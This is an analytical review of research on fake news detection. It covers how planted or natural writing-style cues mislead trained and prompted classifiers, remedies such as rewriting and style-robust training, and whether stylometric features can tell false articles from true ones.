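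DeBERTa's 6.4% accuracy is too low to come from guessing. In a test of 200 balanced items, the largest size here, a guesser's accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 points, so 6.4% is about 12 standard errors below chance. Reversing every verdict would give 93.6% accuracy, so the verdicts carry a great deal of information about the label. The detector must be relying on something that points to the right label in training and the wrong one in the test, and only the planted cue was arranged to do that.

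A simple model puts a number on it. Suppose the detector follows the cue for a share r of the items, always wrongly in the test, and judges the rest as accurately as it judged the original texts, with accuracy a. Its test accuracy is then

(1 − r) × a.

With a = 0.802 and a test accuracy of 0.064, r is 0.92. DeBERTa behaves as if it classified 92% of the items by word choice and the remaining 8% by everything else.

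This reasoning works only if the test set is balanced. If the reversed splits contain only fakes, a detector that labeled every article real would score 0% without using any cue.

### Did the rewriting keep the facts?

If a rewrite changes the facts, a detector may be right to change its verdict. To check for this, Wan and colleagues gave three annotators 100 pairs of an original text and its rewrite, mixed with 100 pairs of unrelated texts, and asked whether the two texts in each pair described the same fact. The annotators were right 94.0%, 87.0% and 92.5% of the time, and they agreed well with each other. Detectors trained and tested on rewritten texts in the ordinary way, without a planted cue, also scored almost as well as before.

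The 91.2% average may overstate how well the rewrites kept the facts, because half of the pairs were easy to recognise as unrelated. If all the errors fell on the genuine pairs, the annotators thought that about 18 of the 100 rewrites no longer described the same fact. Recognising the same event is also a looser standard than checking that every detail is intact.

The printed examples show that rewriting can add details. One original reports that a passenger plane has crashed in the French Alps, and the version in complex words adds a "calamitous loss of life". Another says that hostages are being held in a Sydney café. The version developed into a news story adds a time of day and places a gunman among the hostages, and Wan and colleagues say that this method invents many details. Llama 3 also often refused to rewrite false claims when it was asked to write as a particular kind of author,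 so any refusal left in the data would mark a text as fake.

Such errors cannot explain a score of 6.4%, since changed facts would at most make some of the labels wrong. They matter more when a test finds a drop of a few points. Newer tests also assume that a rewritten article keeps its label. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026) has GPT-4o rewrite test articles to express emotions such as anger and joy. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) instructs the rewriting model to keep every fact and add no new claims. This is a sensible precaution, but the rewrites still need checking.

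### Rewriting as a remedy

Since a language model can plant a cue, it might also remove one. Wan and colleagues rewrote every text again before training and testing, aiming to make the wording of fake and real items alike. They paraphrased each text, summarised its facts or made its sentiment neutral. The table shows DeBERTa's average accuracy in per cent.

| Planted cue | No remedy | Paraphrase | Factual summary | Neutral sentiment |
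|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of general rewriting | 11.2 | 30.2 | 36.2 | 21.3 |
| Sentiment | 19.2 | 22.7 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Tone | 6.7 | 52.5 | 48.6 | 50.6 |
| Word choice | 6.4 | 56.9 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| Author's age | 74.6 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 72.2 |
| Author's gender | 74.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 | 72.8 |

The gains are large, reaching 838% for one of the other detectors, whose accuracy rose from 6.8% to 63.9%. But relative gains from such a low base make the method look better than it is. With a remedy, nine of DeBERTa's twelve scores in the first four rows are still below 50%, and all twelve are far below the 80.2% on the original texts, so the rewritten texts must have kept part of the cue. In the last two rows, where there is hardly any cue to remove, the remedies lower the scores by 1 to 5 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that the extra rewriting may slightly alter whether a text is true.

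Paraphrasing undoes a difference in word choice but leaves sentiment almost untouched, presumably because a faithful paraphrase of an angry text is still angry. Summaries work better against sentiment. Someone who doesn't know which cue a dataset contains would have to combine remedies. On AntiVax with planted sentiment, DeBERTa scored 44.8% after neutral rewriting alone and 69.2% when the rewritten text was then summarized.

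The scores in *Truth over Tricks* show that the detectors rely less on the planted cue. They don't establish the abstract's claim that the method forces models to rely on deeper semantic understanding. The detectors may instead use another feature of the wording that survives a paraphrase. The results on the two question-answering datasets make that plausible, because the fake and real statements differ in little except the answer, and DeBERTa reached only 66.0% and 61.5% even on the original statements.

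### Earlier attempts to neutralise style

Researchers had tried to remove style before language models made rewriting easy. Kelk and colleagues applied filters and style changes to claims and evidence in response to *Automatic Fake News Detection: Are Models Learning to Reason?* by Hansen, Hansen and Lima (2021).

Kelk and colleagues also tried the opposite, giving the model more information about emotion. They used a dictionary that rates about 6,000 words for the intensity of eight emotions. "Suffering", for example, adds 0.844 to a text's sadness score. A model with these scores had the highest macro F1 on the Snopes claims, 0.344, against 0.295 for the plain model. Adding the claim to the evidence improved its F1 by 0.038. When the model received only counts of emotional words, without their intensity, adding the claim didn't help. Kelk and colleagues conclude that fact-checking models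 rely on emotionally charged writing. But these F1 scores, like their others, are close to what guessing would give, and a gain from added emotion features doesn't show what the plain model was using.

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, used restyling to attack detectors. They changed only the test articles, using a language model to rewrite the fake ones in the style of CNN and the real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, a tabloid. This measures how much a detector relies on the style that occurs naturally in its training data, which the planted cues of Wan and colleagues cannot measure.

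TruthOverTricks ran the test on thirteen detectors, using PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN (a collection of news from reliable and unreliable outlets). The table shows F1 in per cent on the original articles and the loss after restyling.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 85.0, loses 12.7 | 74.5, loses 5.5 | 81.0, loses 24.6 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.4, loses 11.2 | 74.1, loses 3.1 | 82.1, loses 29.7 |
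| GPT-3.5, prompted | 69.6, loses 27.5 | 56.3, loses 16.7 | 80.0, loses 20.3 |
| LLaMA2-13B, prompted | 63.2, loses 29.9 | 53.5, loses 27.8 | 71.0, loses 38.3 |

The paper's best-known number, a decline of up to 38 points, comes from a prompted language model, not a detector trained on fake news. The trained detectors lost much less than in Wan and colleagues' experiment, which fits the difference in design, because natural style is a less reliable cue than a planted one. On GossipCop the trained detectors' scores barely fell, perhaps because real and fake celebrity stories already read much alike.

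Wu and colleagues then trained a detector, SheepDog, on varied styles. For every training article, a language model writes one version in a sober style and one in a sensational style. The detector learns from the label of the original, as usual, and pays a penalty whenever its verdict on a rewritten version differs from its verdict on the original. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With p for the original's probabilities and q for the rewritten version's, it is

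Σ p × ln(p / q),

summed over "fake" and "real". If the detector gives the original a 90% chance of being fake and the sober version 60%, the penalty is 0.23. If it gives the sober version 85%, the penalty is only 0.01.

SheepDog also learns to predict why an article is fake, using reasons that a language model picks from a list, such as a lack of credible sources. Wu and colleagues report that SheepDog withstands restyling significantly better than earlier detectors. Unlike the virtual adversarial training that did little for Kishi and colleagues, SheepDog's training changes the style itself, which the detector should learn to ignore. A verdict that stays the same after rewriting can still be wrong if it depends on something the rewriting doesn't change, such as the topic.

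### How prompted language models react

Wan and colleagues conclude that prompted language models are robust because Llama 3's accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 56.9% when the cue was word choice. Their design cannot show this, because the two models were not trained on the labelled texts and so could not learn the planted cue. Their accuracy was also under 60% to begin with, which left little room for it to fall.

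Averaging the two arrangements also hides any bias the models already had. A model that calls every informal text fake and every formal one real scores 0% when the fakes are formal and the real items informal, and 100% when the pairing is reversed. Its average is 50%, the same as for a model that ignores tone and guesses. Averaging doesn't hide this bias in a trained detector, because the detector learns whichever pairing is in its training data and is then tested on the reverse.

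The attack by Wu and colleagues restyles articles only in the harmful direction, and language models do badly on it. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested three prompted models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same three datasets in November 2026. Each of their four restyled test sets puts the fakes in the style of CNN or the New York Times and the real articles in the style of the National Enquirer or The Sun. The table shows accuracy on the two larger datasets, using the most harmful of the four sets in each case.

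| Model | LUN, original | LUN, restyled | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.869 | 0.371 | 0.596 | 0.328 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.887 | 0.407 | 0.623 | 0.314 |
| Mistral | 0.773 | 0.403 | 0.585 | 0.357 |

All the restyled scores are significantly below 0.5, and so are those on PolitiFact. By the reasoning above, these models were biased toward some styles before anyone gave them a label, rather than just guessing at random.

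Singh and colleagues leave open whether the errors come mostly from disguised fakes or from disguised real articles, but their results give some evidence. On LUN, Llama 3 scored about 0.37 on the two test sets whose real articles were rewritten in the style of the National Enquirer, and about 0.59 on the two that used the style of The Sun. The fakes had the same disguises in both pairs, so the 22-point gap must come from the real articles. If half the articles are real, the verdict on at least 44% of the real ones depended on which tabloid the rewriting imitated.

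Similarly, in a separate comparison, accuracy hardly changed when a language model rewrote both real and fake articles in an objective or neutral tone. Sensational or emotional rewrites lowered it to between 58% and 83% of its original level, as we would expect if the detector started labelling nearly everything fake.

The models also stayed confident when they were wrong. Singh and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For Llama 3 on LUN, it rose from 0.016 on the original articles to about 0.33 under attack. A moderator who sent only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would miss most of these errors.

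Singh and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 wrote all the sober and sensational versions, and that its sensational style may be unusually uniform. They also note that the rewrites may be so unlike ordinary text that the models would do worse at any task. Asking the same models to identify the topics of the rewritten articles would test this, but nobody has yet done so. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024.

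Newer and larger models may be less sensitive to wording. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested four of them on real GossipCop articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 called real entertainment stories fake 10.1 percentage points more often than real hard news, and GPT-5.2 did so 8.8 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. When Lai had entertainment stories rewritten in the style of hard news with their claims intact, the verdicts changed little and inconsistently. The gap in the first two models may therefore come from the subject, or from claims about private life that the models treat as impossible to verify.

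This is consistent with Singh and colleagues, who also found that sober rewriting changes little. Lai did not test the kind of rewriting that hurt detection, which was making hard news sound like a tabloid. Until someone tests this on current models, we won't know how much sensational rewriting affects them.

Models that judge claims using more than text also seem fairly stable. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) found that stylistic rewriting left the accuracy of models of several sizes and families largely unchanged. The predicted probabilities shifted, but most were so close to 0 or 1 that the verdict stayed the same.

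### Changing the facts while keeping the wording

A detector that ignored its input would pass any rewording test, because its verdict would never change. To catch this, the researcher changes a fact, keeps nearly all the wording, and checks whether the verdict changes.

*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) altered paragraphs of financial news as little as possible so that each made a different claim. Fourteen language models did about as well as guessing when they judged a single paragraph, but they were accurate when they saw the altered paragraph next to the original. Results from a classifier given only surface features suggested that simple traces of the editing did not cause the difference. The models could evidently understand what the change meant, but they had nothing in the single paragraph to check it against.

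## Whether writing style can tell false news from true

A classifier can use a paragraph's writing style even when it has nothing to check the paragraph against. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, has a good record of identifying authors. In the 1960s, Mosteller and Wallace used word counts to predict who wrote historical documents, and researchers have since used similar methods to identify criminals on internet forums. If style can show who wrote a text, it might also show that the author made the story up.

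### The case for style

Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2018), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, trace the idea that writing style can reveal false news to forensic psychology. The Undeutsch hypothesis, named after a German psychologist, holds that memories of real experiences differ in content and quality from those of imagined events. Investigators based tests of witness statements on it, and computer scientists later applied the same reasoning to news. *We Built a Fake News & Click-bait Filter* (2018) argues that people who write to deceive often use a different style. Its classifier counts words, symbols and capital letters in the headline and body, and measures how many words the two share.

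Style can be analysed as soon as an article is available. A fact-checker needs evidence that may not exist yet, and a system that tracks how a story spreads has to let it spread first. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) therefore describes style-based methods as suitable for catching fake news before it reaches social media. Qiao, Wiechmann and Kerz (2020), in *A Language-Based Approach to Fake News Detection Through Interpretable Features and BRNN*, add that such methods scale well and rely on habits that fabricators do not consciously control. Measures such as sentence complexity also let an editor see why a text scored badly, which is hard with a large neural network.

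Qiao and colleagues deleted the Reuters tag and 6,251 duplicates from ISOT, then computed 154 broad measures of style and did about as well as the best word-based models. But all of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters, so the result shows that these measures can recognise a news agency and leaves open whether they can detect false news.

Style may not reliably separate false news from true. Reporters rarely describe their own experiences, so the difference between writing from memory and writing from imagination may not apply to them. Someone who repeats a false story in good faith isn't lying and may not write like a liar. Fabricators can also adapt. *A Survey of Fake News* describes a cat-and-mouse game in which they learn from every successful detector what to avoid.

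### Partisan style and false content

Potthast and colleagues tested whether writing style distinguishes false news from true, using articles that nine publishers posted on Facebook during seven weekdays in September 2016. Three publishers were mainstream (ABC News, CNN and Politico). The other six, three on the left and three on the right, were hyperpartisan, meaning extremely one-sided. BuzzFeed journalists had rated each article as mostly true, a mixture of true and false, mostly false, or without factual content. Potthast and colleagues counted the mixed and mostly false articles as fake and left out those without factual content.

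| Publishers | Articles with a rating | Counted as fake |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 814 | 8 (1%) |
| Left-wing | 248 | 66 (27%) |
| Right-wing | 501 | 225 (45%) |

Potthast and colleagues measured style with features that included short sequences of characters, stop words and parts of speech, ten readability scores, the share of quoted words and the length of paragraphs. They dropped rare features, because most of these were specific to a single publisher. In each of three rounds, they trained a random forest on articles from six publishers, two of each orientation, and tested it on articles from the other three, so every publisher was tested once.

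An earlier version of the paper, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017), gives the full results. The style scores for the three main tasks are the same in the published version.

| Task | F1 from style | F1 from word counts | F1 if every article gets the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find hyperpartisan articles among all | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Find satire among satire and real news | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
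| Find fake articles among hyperpartisan ones | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Potthast and colleagues conclude that style-based fake news detection does not work. Their classifier caught 49% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 41% of the real articles. Its accuracy was 0.55, lower than the 0.61 from calling every article real. Its F1 for detecting fakes was 0.46, lower than the 0.56 from calling every article fake. That comparison makes the result look slightly worse than it is, because calling everything fake earns a fairly high F1 when fakes are common. Calling a random half of the articles fake would give an F1 of 0.44, so the classifier did about as well as chance.

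The experiment left out the mainstream articles, which explains much of its result. Shrestha and Spezzano kept them, and their random forest reached a ROC-AUC of 0.81 on what appears to be the same set of articles, using only the style of headlines. Mainstream publishers supplied 8 of the 299 fakes and 64% of the real articles. A classifier that only separated hyperpartisan from mainstream publishers, and did so perfectly, would therefore give a high score to 97% of the fakes and a low score to 64% of the real articles, for a ROC-AUC of (0.97 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.81. No real classifier separates them perfectly, so theirs must have used other cues as well, perhaps the habits of individual publishers. But a classifier can score 0.81 on this collection without being able to tell a publisher's false stories from its true ones.

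Extremely partisan articles had a recognisable style, which the left and the right shared. The style-based classifier still labelled 74% of left-wing articles hyperpartisan when it had been trained without any. When it was trained without right-wing articles, it labelled 66% of them correctly, compared with 48% for a classifier based on word counts.

A method called unmasking trains a classifier to separate two groups of texts by their 250 most frequent words, then repeatedly removes the most useful words and retrains. If accuracy falls quickly, only a few words separated the groups, so their styles are similar. Accuracy fell faster for left against right than for either against the mainstream, which again suggests that left and right are closer in style to each other than to the mainstream.

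The satire result is less certain. It comes from 360 articles, a quarter of them used for testing, so its accuracy of 0.82 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The paper does not describe keeping publishers separate between the training and test articles, so the classifier may have learned the habits of a few satire sites.

The low score for fake news doesn't prove that falsehood has no effect on style. The study had only 749 rated hyperpartisan articles, and most of the fakes among them mixed true and false content. Averaging over a whole article might hide stylistic differences in its false paragraphs. But the study does show that features good enough to identify partisan writing across publishers were nearly useless for finding falsehood within it.

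### When a language model writes both the true and the false text

If fabricators write differently from honest reporters, a language model could remove the difference by writing for both. Schuster, Shah and colleagues tested this in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) with Grover, a language model trained on news. They retrained Grover's detector, which looks for machine-written articles, for each experiment.

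In one experiment, Grover answered a question about each of a set of CNN articles, and its answer was added to the article as a sentence. One article reported that Argentina's president, Cristina Fernandez, had defended a tax on grain exports. Grover's answer to the question of who had appealed for dialogue and respect was Hilda Duhalde, an opponent of the president. The researchers threw out the 29% of answers that made no sense and checked the rest by hand, counting an answer as fake if it contained any false statement. They also deleted the sentence with the correct answer from each article, so the detector could not check Grover's answer against it.

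In the other experiment, they took New York Times articles, deleted some instances of "not" or "no" and inserted the same number elsewhere. They used the language model GPT-2 to find places where a negation would sound natural. Because the total stayed the same, counting negations did not help detect the changes.

| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human articles from ones written by GPT-2 | 94% |
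| Human articles from ones with a single machine-written sentence at the end | 95% |
| Human answers from Grover's answers | 83% |
| Grover's true answers from its false ones | 71% |
| Original articles from copies with 2 changed negations | 53% |
| Original articles from copies with 6 changed negations | 65% |
| Original articles from copies with 10 changed negations | 65% |

The detector was much better at telling whether a machine had written a text than whether the text was true. The fairest comparison is between the two rows about Grover's answers, since both cover single sentences of the same kind. The gap there is 12 points, half the 24-point gap between 95% and 71%.

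Part of the detector's 71% accuracy comes from answer length. An answer with more statements has more chances of containing a false one, so the false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length scored 56%. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%. Some of the remaining success may come from content, because the detector also had the rest of the article and could have detected a name that didn't fit.

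One volunteer did the detector's task on about 100 examples and got an F1 of 0.68, compared with the detector's 0.71. Another, who was allowed to look things up, got 0.84. With one volunteer in each condition, the gap between their scores could partly reflect differences between the two people, but looking things up would be expected to help.

The negation labels are also imperfect. Schuster and colleagues reviewed altered articles that people had mistaken for originals and found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them. A detector could not be expected to catch the rest, so the 53% score somewhat understates its ability.

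Grover and GPT-2 are far weaker than current models, but newer models also did poorly on small factual changes in the question-answering statements of TruthOverTricks and in the altered financial news. None of these tests covers wholly invented articles, which may be easier to recognise than a changed fact.

Schuster and colleagues also warn about benchmarks in which every machine-written text is fake and every human-written one is real. The origin of a text then predicts its label, as it does in ISOT. A detector could score 95% on such a benchmark and still flag the work of every honest reporter who uses a writing assistant.

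### From rated publishers to fact-checked articles

The best evidence that writing style can help distinguish false news from true comes from Hoy and Koulouri (2025), in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*. They trained classifiers on the 2020 and 2021 editions of NELA, which label articles by publisher, and tested them on links shared on Facebook that fact-checkers had rated individually. To stop a few large outlets from dominating, they took at most 285 articles from each source. After they removed pages that no longer existed, they had 10,529 fake and 10,487 real articles for training. Each test used 500 fake and 500 real articles from the Facebook collection.

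They compared representations based on words with five sets of style features, such as average word length, types of punctuation, parts of speech and words that express emotion. They also proposed four "social-monetisation" features, which describe the web page instead of the text by counting its advertisements and its links to other sites, to Facebook and to Twitter. They reasoned that many fake news sites exist to earn money from advertising and need readers to share their stories.

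The table shows the accuracy of the best model of each kind on the Facebook links and its score in cross-validation on NELA.

| Input and model | NELA | Facebook links |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, neural network | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Text, fine-tuned BERT | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Text, fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 34 style features, gradient boosting | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Larger style set and page features, gradient boosting | 0.94 | 0.75 |
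| 33 selected style and page features, gradient boosting | 0.91 | 0.76 |

LightGBM, one of the classifiers tested on WELFake, uses gradient boosting. Without training on the task, LLaMA scored 0.50 on the Facebook links, the same as guessing. That version has only one billion parameters, so its score is weak evidence of what the leading language models can do.

The two kinds of model also made different mistakes. The fine-tuned LLaMA caught 95% of the fakes but labelled 53% of the real articles fake, while the classifier with 34 style features got 73% of each class right. For a platform that wants to avoid flagging accurate reporting, this difference matters more than the two-point gap in accuracy.

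Comparing only the best model of each kind exaggerates the advantage of style, however. Accuracy on the Facebook links averaged 0.66 over all 30 combinations of style features and algorithm, and 0.65 over the 27 combinations based on words. One set of 21 style features never exceeded 0.64. Adding the four page features raised the average for style from 0.66 to 0.68, so counting advertisements and links helped more than switching from word features to style features did.

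The top score of 0.76 is also slightly inflated. Hoy and Koulouri chose the 33 features partly by how much they helped on the Facebook data, then tested the smaller set on the same data. The gain over the full set was one point, so this makes little difference to the overall result.

In an earlier experiment, *An Investigation into the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (Hoy, 2024) trained classifiers on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three. Style features again scored higher, averaging 0.52 against 0.47 for TF-IDF, but both are close to guessing and the averages may not mean much. Models trained on one of two Kaggle datasets and tested on the other averaged 0.31 in one direction and 0.30 in the other, well below chance. One of these two datasets was involved in six train-test pairings, all of which scored below 0.5, while the other six pairings all scored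 above it. A reversed label key in that dataset would produce this pattern, and if that is the cause, the models with the lowest scores actually transferred best.

### Capitals, punctuation and length among the useful features

Hoy and Koulouri used permutation importance to find out which features the larger style model relied on. This method shuffles one feature's values among the articles and measures how much accuracy drops. Exclamation marks ranked first on both NELA and the Facebook links. On the Facebook links, according to the chart in Hoy's thesis, advertisements ranked second, links to Facebook fifth and words in capitals sixth. The number of words ranked only about 29th of the 33 useful features.

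The ranking gives limited support to the old advice about capitals and exclamation marks. Permutation importance measures how much the model depends on a feature, not which class the feature points to. Hoy and Koulouri also collected all the text on each web page, including menus and notices, so capitals may come from a navigation bar and exclamation marks from a request to subscribe. The word count also covers the whole page, not just the article. The study did not measure headline length separately, so it neither supports nor contradicts the earlier findings about long headlines.

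On the Facebook links, single quotation marks ranked third and possessive endings, as in "the mayor's", ranked fourth. Both may depend on whether a website uses straight or curly apostrophes, which has nothing to do with the news. Converting all apostrophes to one form would show whether the two features keep their rank.

### Why broad measures carry over, and what they carry

Broad style measures have an advantage on new publishers. The phrase "featured image" helps only with the few websites that print it, while every website uses exclamation marks at some rate. A model with 33 numbers per article also has less room to memorise publishers than one with 10,000 word weights, though it can still memorise some. A support vector machine with 118 features from a dictionary of word categories scored 0.97 on NELA and 0.67 on the Facebook links, a drop as large as that of many word-based models.

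Przybyła (2020), in *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, tested classifiers on 103,219 documents from 223 sources. Ordinary text classifiers overfit to the sources in their training data, but two classifiers designed to use style stayed accurate on unseen sources. One of these relied mostly on sensational and emotional vocabulary. Media experts had labelled the sources and not the individual documents, so the test shows only that style identifies a kind of outlet.

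Hoy and Koulouri's test labels apply to individual articles, but their models could have achieved the same score by recognising the kind of publisher rather than falsehood itself. If most of the links that fact-checkers rated false came from sensational websites full of advertisements, a model that recognised such sites would appear to detect false articles. Hoy and Koulouri also mention no step to remove outlets that appear in both NELA and the Facebook collection, so some of the publishers may not have been new to the models.

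Balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, allows a rough comparison with Potthast and colleagues. Their style classifier scored about 0.76 at telling hyperpartisan from mainstream articles, but 0.54 at telling fake from real articles within the hyperpartisan group. Hoy and Koulouri's best models scored 0.75 and 0.76, about the same as the earlier classifier's score for telling kinds of publisher apart. The datasets and features differ, so this is only suggestive. A better test would use outlets that have both true and false articles in the Facebook collection, and measure how well the 33 features rank false articles above true ones within each outlet. A score near 0.75 would be strong evidence that style tracks falsehood, while a score near 0.5 would mean that the model recognises publishers.

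### Choosing what to check, and ruling on an article

Even weak evidence can help decide what to read first. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged article is false are

odds before flagging × (share of false articles flagged / share of true articles flagged).

Hoy and Koulouri's 33-feature model flagged 79% of the fake articles and 27% of the real ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an article is false by about 2.9. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new articles are false, and that the model performs as well as it did on the Facebook links. It would flag about 40 false articles and 257 true ones. A fact-checker who read all the flagged articles would find about 40 false ones, compared with about 15 in the same number picked at random. But a "probably false" label on every flagged article would be wrong about six times in seven.

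Potthast and colleagues suggest using their hyperpartisan classifier as a filter before human fact-checking. In their collection, it caught 89% of the hyperpartisan articles but flagged 38% of the mainstream ones. If, within each group, it flags true and false articles at the same rate, fact-checkers would read 62% of the articles and find about 88% of the fakes. If they instead read everything from the six hyperpartisan publishers, they would read 48% of the articles and find 97% of the fakes. A style filter is therefore useful mainly for websites that nobody has rated yet.

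Ranking whole websites should be more reliable than ranking articles because it averages many weak signals, but articles on one site share a house style, so a classifier's errors on them are correlated. If the errors were independent, a classifier that flags 60% of a bad site's articles would identify the site 93% of the time by majority vote over 51 articles. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers, which voted this way, still misjudged some sites with more than 1,000 articles.

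A local news site run by volunteers might print headlines in capitals, use plenty of exclamation marks, depend on advertisements and ask readers to share its stories on Facebook, yet report accurately on floods and council meetings. The model would probably flag most of its stories, and collecting more of them would only make the verdict on the site look more certain. A fabricator who copied the style of a news agency and kept advertisements off the page would pass. Bozarth and Budak found that most of their classifiers flagged small credible sites more often than large ones, which suggests that the problem is real.

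Hoy also warns that such models may misclassify opinion, speculation and satire as disinformation. Potthast and colleagues note that platforms have already tried warnings and cutting off advertising income. A wrong verdict could therefore close a small outlet that depends on advertising, and under Hoy and Koulouri's features its advertisements would also have counted against it.

A style score can be used to choose which unfamiliar sites a person looks at first, but it should not be used to label, demote or remove an article. The person who checks an article should judge the evidence before seeing the score, so that the score does not influence them. The annotators of the French dataset worked without seeing the web address for the same reason.
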